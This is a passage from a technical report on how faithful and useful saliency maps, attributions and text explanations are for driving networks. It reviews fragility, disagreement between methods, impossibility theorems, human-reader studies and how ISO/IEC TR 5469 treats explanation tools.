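The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for both digit networks. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave each network a different map. Zero means white in the copy, so keeping a baseline of zeros unintentionally changes it from black to white. Integrated Gradients gave both networks the same map when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, which is black in either encoding. When the shift varied from pixel to pixel, however, none of the baselines tested kept its map unchanged.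 SmoothGrad did not help, because its maps changed whenever those of the method it averaged did.

An engineer can largely avoid this fault by recording how the input is encoded and choosing the baseline as a picture rather than a number. This matters because many image networks subtract an average colour from every photograph, so a baseline of zero is a shade of grey.

### Small changes to the image

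Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, a change that is hard to see. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most highlighted pixels remained in the top 1,000. This was true for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation.

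The result is less alarming for someone who looks at the whole map than for someone who relies on individual pixels, because the random changes left the maps' overall shape mostly intact. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. Larger shifts are possible, and people can also deliberately produce misleading maps, so an assessor should not rely only on maps that the manufacturer supplies.

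The cause is curvature. If $\delta$ is a small change to the image $x$, the slopes of the score $S$ change by approximately

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where the matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how quickly each slope changes as each pixel changes. A linear model has no curvature, so its map never changes. A network of ReLU units consists of linear pieces that meet at sharp bends, and the slopes jump wherever the image crosses one.

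A network that outputs the larger of two pixel values can compute it as $x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$. The score is 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), but the slopes are (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Changing each pixel by 0.01 therefore moves the entire map from one pixel to the other. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the problem is worse for large images, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up. In their experiments, maps were more stable for the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

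They also point out that both maps are correct, because the network's sensitivity really did change. The fragility is therefore in the network rather than the method. This supports using the gradient as a measurement of sensitivity, but not as evidence of how a detector behaves in general.

### Smoother maps and smoother networks

SmoothGrad smooths the bend by averaging slopes over noisy copies of the input. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averaged slopes in the example are about (0.53, 0.47) at one point and (0.47, 0.53) at the other. This stability requires dozens of extra network runs and loses some detail. The smoothed map no longer shows that the original score depended on only one of the two pixels.

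The alternative is to make the network itself smoother. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest training methods that limit its non-linearity, but did not test them. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work showing that people can often interpret the gradients of image networks trained to resist small changes.

Readable gradients are more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Robust training also takes longer and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A manufacturer would have to show that steadier maps and steadier decisions under small disturbances justify any additional missed signs.

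### Retraining with another random seed

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found that changing only the seed affected the explanations that attention weights, gradients and LIME gave for text models. Averaging the models' weights during training reduced the spread in their performance by 72% on average, but this figure does not measure the explanations.

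In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that retraining changed the order of feature importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their preprint mostly concerns decision trees and tables of named features, so it is only indirect evidence about camera systems, but the cause they identify applies there too. When two features nearly always occur together, a model can learn to rely on either. One stop-sign detector might learn the octagon and another the stop line, with the same accuracy on images where both are present.

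In that case the detectors differ, so their maps should too. An engineer can check by painting out the line and running both detectors again. If only one score falls, the maps reflect a real difference that did not show up in the accuracy figures. If both scores change in the same way, the difference between the maps is more likely to be noise.

Coarser summaries can be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides Grad-CAM maps into a grid of 16 by 16 regions and correlates the regions' importance between models trained for different purposes. Most of these correlations were highly stable across random seeds in two common image networks.

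Changing a model's architecture can also change the explanation. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a medical imaging study in which saliency maps were consistently hard to reproduce across architectures. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) makes a similar point about linear models and decision trees, which can classify a person identically but produce different feature attributions. Saliency maps used in a safety case therefore have to be computed from the exact weights in the car and recomputed after every update.

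### How often methods disagree

Even for one image and one set of weights, the map depends on the attribution method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The data scientists objected when methods disagreed about which features were most important, in what order, or whether a feature counted for or against the decision, but they did not mind differing numbers, since the methods use different scales.

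Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints. Suppose one method's top three features are, in order, the lettering, the rim and the post, and another's are the lettering, the stop line and the rim. The methods share two of the three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only the lettering has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is 0.33.

On photographs, agreement depended heavily on the pair of methods compared. LIME and Kernel SHAP, applied to the same superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001, or practically none. On tabular data about criminal defendants, gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, and the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, but methods from different pairs disagreed.

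This pattern suggests that many disagreements reflect different calculations rather than errors. SmoothGrad averages local slopes, while Integrated Gradients divides the change in output from a baseline among the input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that calculate the same quantity. It advises engineers to check first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare how they treat missing features. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to dependence and interaction between features, and searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree.

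Practitioners rarely investigate in this way. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When they preferred one, they most often cited the method's theory or publication date (33%) or said its result matched their intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements between explanations in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but relying on intuition is a concern for safety work because it favours plausible maps over faithful ones.

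Agreement between explanation methods does not show that their explanations are correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from satellite radar, notes that explanations can agree and still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more, so their agreement partly reflects the training objective. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between two such methods is not independent evidence that either is right.

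### Different behaviour with the same attribution

One of those axioms is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. A model with a single input has only one attribution, so for a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, every complete method must return $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Score as a function of $x$ | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 1$ |
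|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x - x^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose $x$ is the contrast of a sign. The first function and $3x - 2x^2$ both have an attribution of 1, but when the contrast drops from 1 to 0.9, the score falls to 0.9 for the first and rises to 1.08 for the second. The last two functions both have an attribution of 0, although one of them depends on the contrast. A positive attribution therefore does not show that more of a feature would raise the score, and a zero does not show that the network's output does not depend on the feature.

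*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for methods that are complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. The example above therefore still works when the score includes terms for thousands of other pixels.

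The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range around the input where the engineer wants to predict the network's behaviour, as a black baseline usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible networks includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. One can then choose any behaviour near the input and adjust the function elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value.

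Suppose an engineer uses only the attribution to decide whether a detector reacts to the stop line. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a detector that reacts, and specificity the probability of clearing one that does not, each for the least favourable detector. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is at most 10%. Always giving the same answer, or tossing a coin, does equally well.

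### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee fails in the worst case, which may not resemble a trained stop-sign detector. Linear models are an exception because attributions describe them correctly. The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient answers the question perfectly for sufficiently small changes, though it can fail for larger ones.

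They also examined average cases. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution contradicted the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

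The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it appears, because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, while an engineer normally asks about a region such as the stop line. The theorem also covers groups of features, so grouping pixels does not restore a guarantee, but the experiment doesn't show how badly region-level maps perform in practice.

### Querying the network directly

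Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. For the stop line, the question could be whether the score changes by at least 0.05 at any point as the line fades from fully visible to absent. The engineer generates images with randomly chosen levels of fading and compares their scores with the original image's score.

They prove a guarantee for this kind of test if the slope of the score never exceeds a known limit $L$, which prevents a reaction from hiding in an extremely narrow range. If $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change that matters, $\delta$ the range to search and $n$ the number of runs, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

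$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $L = \delta = 1$, 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90% and 44 runs give 99%. Choosing $L$ is difficult because engineers often can't establish a tight limit for a deep network. The number of runs is also a problem if the question involves many features at once. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 runs for 90% sensitivity, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Fading the whole line together avoids this by reducing the question to one dimension, but someone first has to suspect that the line matters. A saliency map can still be useful for finding features to test.

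### Replies and later theorems

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complex functions and offer no clear way forward, although querying the model directly is one. It proves that attributing scores to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributing scores to groups of features, which supports treating the pixels of a stop line as one feature.

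Günther and colleagues examine whether an explanation provides information about a network beyond the prediction itself. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the network could be. If the network could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function could take almost any value a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if there are known limits on the function's slopes and curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the point. Their proofs concern tabular data, but the conditions are consistent with the experiments on fragile maps. A manufacturer that wants to use a map as evidence about more than one image would have to supply such a limit or guarantee with it.

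Caraker and colleagues prove a limit on rankings across training runs. If two equally accurate detectors are trained from different seeds, and one relies more on the octagon while the other relies more on the stop line, a ranking that puts the same feature first for both must be wrong about one of them. They propose averaging the importance values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable, which reduced reversals to below 1% in their tests. A manufacturer that found a tie between the octagon and the stop line would learn that its training data do not determine which one a detector learns to use, but an assessor still would not know which one the detector in the car uses.

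## What the tools have found in driving systems and how well people read them

To test whether a network relies on the part of an image that a saliency map highlights, an engineer can move or cover that part and see whether the output changes. Two studies from 2017 did this for networks that steer a car.

### Moving the salient regions in PilotNet

PilotNet is a research network from the chip maker NVIDIA that steers a car using images from a front camera. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. It outputs the inverse of the turning radius, so 0 means straight ahead and 0.02 means a curve with a radius of 50 metres. NVIDIA trained it to imitate human drivers.

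Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, looked for the objects that influence its steering. Their method uses only activations:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all channels into a single map.
2. Enlarge the map of the top layer to the size of the map below it and multiply the two, position by position.
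3. Repeat this with each lower layer down to the input image, then scale the result to between 0 and 1.

A position stays bright only if it is active in every layer. If the five averaged activations at a lane marking are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, their product is 0.36. A shadow with 0.9 in the first two layers and 0.1 in the other three has a product of 0.0008 and disappears from the map.

The calculation was fast enough to run on the test car's computer. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the cars parked along the side. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type that Bojarski and colleagues believed was absent from the training data.

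However, this calculation leaves out the three fully connected layers, whose weights determine how the activations affect the steering. Replacing those weights with random numbers would not change the map, so the map alone cannot show that a bright region influences the output.

Bojarski and colleagues tested this influence separately. They divided each image into the salient regions, widened by 30 pixels, and the background, then shifted one sideways and kept the other in place. Over 200 images, shifting the salient regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the entire image, and the change was proportional to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

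This is good evidence that the salient regions together control the steering in typical images. It is weaker evidence about unusual images, because the published curves show medians, which can hide a few images where the background mattered. The test also moved all salient regions at once, so it could not distinguish the influence of a lane marking from that of a bush beside it.

Bojarski and colleagues list bushes along the edge of the road among the useful features PilotNet learned without anyone programming them. Bushes are a helpful cue where they follow the road, but relying on them could steer the car wrongly where they curve away from it. A saliency map of a normal road would not reveal this risk.

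*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version of PilotNet that outputs a trajectory instead of a single steering value. To repeat the shift test on this version, an engineer would have to choose which part of the trajectory to measure, such as the car's sideways position two seconds ahead.

### Filtering an attention map

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a steering network with a built-in explanation. The network divides each image into a 10 by 20 grid and uses attention to weight the cells, and these weights form a heat map. A cell with a large weight may not affect the steering, so Kim and Canny added a causal filter. The filter draws 500 random points, with more of them where attention is high, and groups nearby points into regions. It then blacks out one region at a time, measures how much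 worse the steering prediction becomes, and removes regions with no effect from the map.

The filter discarded 62% of the attended regions on one set of driving videos and 58% on another. Kim and Canny call these regions "spurious", but the term usually refers to features that do influence a model's output, and these seemed to have no influence. Most of the regions in the unfiltered map therefore did not appear to be causes of the output.

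The share of irrelevant regions could be somewhat lower than these figures suggest. As with occlusion, the filter may discard both the left and the right lane marking if either is enough to steer by. It also keeps a region only if covering it makes the prediction less accurate, so it would discard a region that misleads the network. A safety engineer should keep every region that changes the output when covered, whether the prediction gets better or worse.

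Attention did not noticeably reduce the network's accuracy. On the larger of these two datasets, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a comparable network without it. But attention maps are not always informative, even as pictures. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added a standard attention layer to ChauffeurNet, a driving model from Waymo, and found the resulting maps "vague and verbose".

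### Uses in development

Kuznietsov and colleagues selected 84 publications on explanation methods for automated driving and identified five uses. The first two are designing networks to be interpretable and approximating an opaque network with a simpler model. The third is monitoring a network's decisions while the car is driving. The fourth is providing auxiliary explanations alongside the output, which includes most of the heat maps and attention maps. The fifth, generating or analysing scenarios for safety validation, is the most directly relevant to a safety case, but only five of the publications fell into this category.

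One group of researchers trained a network to recognise sun glare and used Grad-CAM to locate the glare in the image. Another built a monitor for traffic-sign recognition that computes an occlusion map for each sign and compares it with a stored map for that type of sign. A third removed points from laser-scanner data to find out which ones a detector needed.

Saliency maps can also help find the causes of errors. In a master's thesis at TU Darmstadt and the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Object Detection Error Analysis in Automated Driving*, Kolb (2025) compared two ways of doing this for five types of detection error. The first was to compute maps directly from the detector. The second was to train another model to imitate the detector's errors and compute maps from that model. In both cases, the language model Gemini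 named the highlighted features, and software counted how often each occurred.

Engineers can combine many local explanations into a hypothesis about the detector by comparing these counts between errors and correct detections. Suppose the maps highlight a stop line for 60% of the correctly detected stop signs but only 10% of the missed ones. The detector may depend on the line, or lines may be less common at the junctions where it failed. An engineer would have to test both possibilities.

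The direct approach found features that occurred significantly more or less often in errors. Inspecting these features manually led to a concrete cause for one error type. The second approach was of limited use because the imitating model had too few errors to train on and memorised them. Kolb concluded that saliency maps can narrow the search but cannot determine on their own whether a feature causes an error. Gemini may also introduce mistakes by giving a highlighted region the wrong name.

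### Repairing a spurious feature

The strongest evidence of a tool's value would be a map that reveals an unexpected fault and a repair of that fault that measurably improves driving. None of the studies above documents both. The closest case in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues is a detector for bus charging stations, whose developers used heat maps to identify spurious detections and then to create additional training images. The review reports that this made the detector more robust, but not by how much.

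*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) measures the effect of a repair for a fault known as the copycat problem. A network that learns from recordings of human driving can often predict the driver's next action from the previous one, because the two are usually the same. A network that relies on this shortcut may keep a stopped car still when the road is clear. The table shows results from CARLA, a driving simulator, on roads without other traffic.

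| Network | Successful drives | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 78.4% | 1.6% | 20.0% |
| Only the "key" part of the input | 44.9% | 39.7% | 15.4% |
| Repaired network | 89.8% | 1.6% | 8.6% |

The repair more than halved the timeouts without adding collisions. Restricting the network to the key part of the input was far worse, so removing the information behind a shortcut can do more harm than the shortcut. This supports judging a repair by how the car drives rather than by whether the map looks better. But researchers already knew about the copycat problem, and the paper's activation maps illustrate the repair, so the result is little evidence of whether maps help find faults.

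The clearest example of the full sequence in this field still comes from outside driving. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to diagnose a network that confused gender with profession.

### Text explanations in newer driving models

Many recent driving models are end-to-end, meaning one network turns camera images into a planned trajectory. Masking and gradients still work on such a network once someone has chosen an output to explain. Some models also produce intermediate outputs, such as an overhead map of surrounding road users. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that these show what the network has perceived but cannot directly explain its decision.

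Vision-language-action models, a newer type, also generate text. A model may output "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and then a trajectory. Researchers had already produced text explanations for earlier driving networks, often by using a second model to describe the first one's behaviour. In the newer models, the text comes before the trajectory and can influence it. Text can also express what a heat map cannot, such as that a pedestrian matters because she is about to cross. In these models, text has largely replaced heat maps as the way to present reasons to people.

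In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trajectory depends on the written reasoning in four such models. After each model wrote its reasoning, they edited the text and had the model plan a trajectory from the edited version and the same images. Some edits reversed the stated decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the road was clear. Others inserted a decision from a different scene or deleted all the text.

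A model may react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d_T$ is how far edit $T$ moves the trajectory. The paper also measured how far the trajectory moved when the camera images were blank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reversing the decision moves a trajectory by 0.5 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres and blank images move it by 4 metres. The meaning of the text then accounts for 0.2 metres, or 5% of the effect of blanking the images. In the actual results, changing the meaning also had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras, across models and benchmarks.

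If the images override the text, the text is not a reliable account of why the car acted. The override is arguably still desirable, since a car should not drive towards a pedestrian because a sentence is wrong. The model's design also matters. In AutoVLA, one of the four, the trajectory follows the text as part of the same output sequence. In ORION, another of the four, the planner receives an internal summary instead of the written words, so editing the words may miss part of the reasoning the planner uses.

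Manalu and colleagues also removed the object named in the text from the camera images and ran three of the models again. Image-editing software filled the gap and erased shadows and reflections, which looks far more realistic than a grey square. If the text no longer mentions a removed pedestrian but the car still slows down, something else in the scene may have caused the braking. Overall, they concluded that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

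Other researchers address the same problem in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) and *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026). A plausible sentence needs the same kind of test as a plausible heat map. Manalu and colleagues' image test is a more careful version of Kim and Canny's test with black patches.

### Predicting the model with and without a map

Even a faithful explanation helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion from it, and the driving literature contains little evidence on whether readers do. Kuznietsov and colleagues list no user studies for monitors or auxiliary explanations. They do describe one paper in which people found explanations that highlighted objects more persuasive than ones that highlighted pixels, but more persuasive explanations don't necessarily help people find errors.

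Studies of ordinary image classifiers have tested readers more directly. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of 723 who passed the screening. Participants saw 15 images with the classifier's decisions, five in each of three sessions. After each session, they predicted its decisions on seven new images without maps. During training, some participants saw saliency maps, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that marked conspicuous parts of the image but were unrelated to the classifier.

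In the first of three tasks, a biased classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that a standard classifier often confused. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's output after the last session.

| Maps seen during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
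|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |

Across all sessions, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the biased classifier. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaf task. No method helped significantly with the fox task, which is the most like investigating a detector's errors.

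Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. In the husky task, the location was enough to suggest the rule. For two similar fox species, the maps highlight similar-looking regions, and the reader does not know which detail the network uses to tell them apart. A detector that confuses speed limits of 30 and 80 would present the same difficulty, because both maps would highlight the first digit without showing what the network had detected in it.

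Methods with better deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, were not more useful to people and may even have been slightly less useful. A test of faithfulness therefore cannot replace a test with readers. Faithfulness still needs its own test, because a reader could learn to predict ordinary decisions from a simplified map that omits a rare but dangerous dependence.

### Believing wrong predictions

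In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is wrong. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

Participants shown Grad-CAM maps of birds believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For everyday objects, they believed 70.8% and 55.2%, respectively. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer keeps only the predictions whose maps look convincing. At the rates for birds, about 4.7% of the remaining predictions would still be wrong, and the reviewer would have rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones.

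In another task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier had identified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had misidentified the bird, which is about as often as by guessing.

Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and 10.9% for a high-risk use such as automated driving. A manufacturer that followed this preference could accept a model that misses more signs in exchange for explanations that do not help people notice those errors.

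*HIVE* also tested models that compare parts of an image with stored examples from training. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE*'s questions did not match how those models reach a decision and that people rate vague qualities inconsistently. This criticism weakens the comparison between types of explanation more than it weakens the result for Grad-CAM. A larger limitation for vehicle safety is that *HIVE*'s participants were mostly laypeople with little knowledge of machine learning, and trained safety engineers might do better.

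### A comparison with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located signs of disease in the same images. It tested the maps, not how well people read them. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all were significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident.

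Both patterns are a problem for road use. A distant stop sign is small, and a sign that the detector almost missed has a low score, so the maps may be least precise in the cases an investigator most needs to understand. But like the pointing game, the comparison measures plausibility, so a faithful map would do badly on it if the network recognised a disease from a label on the X-ray.

### Known suspects and unknown faults

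Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained defective models on hand and knee X-rays and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class as a spurious feature. They counted a model as defective if adding the feature to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time. Sound models did so less than 10% of the time.

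They then compared saliency maps using a visual similarity index, where 1 means identical. They regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table shows results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
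| Sound model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective and sound models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag can compute maps for tagged images and see it highlighted, as the first row shows. But the second row is not much lower, so the maps also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model by adding and removing the tag, not proof of a defect. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the engineer knew to look for it.

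The third row covers the case where an engineer does not know about the tag and has only untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the defective model's maps look much like a sound model's. With the other methods they differ considerably, a better result than the paper's conclusion suggests. But the engineer rarely has a sound model for comparison, and retraining with a different random seed can also change the maps.

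*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious features. It compares explanations from defective and sound models, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A measurable difference would show that the explanations contain some information about the defect, but someone would still have to notice the difference and interpret it correctly.

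Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, a ranking of training images by their influence on the prediction, or no explanation. The table shows the median ratings for the defective classifier.

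| Explanation | Not told about possible spurious features | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 |

Participants who did not know what to look for became more cautious when given explanations, but they did not clearly reject the classifier. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected it. TCAV requires someone to name the concept in advance, so its success is further evidence that explanations can help people check for a suspected fault, not that they can help people discover an unknown one.

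Maps did help people discover that the husky classifier used the background, but that background was large and visible in every image, and half of the examples were misclassified. A carmaker's test images are unlikely to make a flaw so easy to notice. If every stop sign in them stands beside a stop line and the detector finds every sign, a faithful map can highlight the line each time, and a reader may still think the line is just a normal part of a junction. Adding a few photographs of signs without lines would produce detection errors for the reader to explain.

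## What vehicle safety standards and approval rules say about explanation tools

None of the documents below is known to specify an explanation method together with a test of its faithfulness and a passing score, so this judgement seems to be left to the individual reader. Some describe saliency maps or activation monitors as useful, but only as guidance. Their binding requirements concern hazards, data, tests and the overall safety argument.

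Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that no standard explicitly addressed data-driven AI in automated driving. Two documents dated 2024 partly fill this gap, but neither is a full International Standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) use weaker formats for subjects that are still changing. A technical report only provides information. A technical specification or a publicly available specification (PAS) may contain requirements but requires less agreement than an International Standard, and a PAS expires after six years at most unless ISO converts it into another format. All of them are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them.

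### ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions across all industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, engineers do not yet know a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. Parts of one component can belong to different classes. In the stop-sign detector, the software library that multiplies the weights could be Class I, while the trained network would more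 likely be Class II or III.

A good enough explanation could help move a function into Class I. TR 5469 describes engineers analysing what a model has learned, extracting that knowledge and building it into ordinary software, which existing standards cover. For example, if a small network that controls following distance had learned a simple braking curve, engineers could program the curve and discard the network. There is no near prospect of doing this for a camera network with millions of weights. TR 5469 considers it "currently impractical to enforce sufficient explanation" for every Class II system.

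It does support more modest uses. Heat maps of the internal nodes that contributed to a decision can help with verification and audits, especially when a system's decision differs from what its developers intended. The engineer then checks whether the explanation is consistent with the safety requirements. For example, a map that highlights the stop line would conflict with a requirement to recognise signs at junctions that have no stop line.

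However, according to TR 5469, understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify a claim that it behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. PilotNet's heat maps have this weakness because they leave out the network's last three layers.

TR 5469 also distinguishes plausible from faithful explanations, though not in those words. It warns that a system can provide clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete information about its decisions. It recommends considering whether the information is sufficient, whether the intended recipient can understand it, whether the results are consistently correct, complete and reproducible, and whether they are adequate for the required confidence.

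The recipient might be a developer, a first responder or a bystander. In one of its examples, a driver takes over from a cautious automated car because he doesn't know there is black ice on the road. A short message about the ice would have helped him, but would not help an assessor find a spurious feature.

These questions are sensible, but TR 5469 gives no way to measure the answers. One question is whether an explanation is complete, yet the later clause on attention maps states that explanations of black-box models are always incomplete. The two are consistent only if "complete" means complete enough for a particular claim, such as that the detector does not depend on stop lines.

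The clause on attention maps has two further weaknesses. It treats "attention map", "saliency map" and "sensitivity map" as synonyms, although attention weights and gradients can highlight different regions of the same image. It also states that human review of the maps promotes an appropriate level of trust, provided that the explanations are consistent with how people understand the data. That condition describes plausibility, and the *HIVE* experiments showed that trust based on plausibility can easily be misplaced. The clause's recommendation that designers use the maps to debug unusual cases and improve training data is better justified.

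Activations appear in TR 5469 mainly as a warning signal. A monitor can use abnormal internal states, such as the strength of a unit's activation, to switch to a simpler backup function or a safe stop. The developers of a monitor should consider:

- which faults it detects,
- how those faults show up while the system is running,
- how well different monitors perform,
- what the system should do after an alarm.

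TR 5469 sets no maximum rate of false alarms or missed errors. It warns that networks are often wrong with high confidence, so engineers have to calibrate a signal based on activation strength before treating it as a probability.

If the monitor uses AI, its developers have to consider how independent it is from the system it monitors. The activation-pattern monitor by Cheng and colleagues is a borderline case. Its comparison of stored patterns is simple enough to review as ordinary software, but all its information comes from the network it checks, so the two can fail together.

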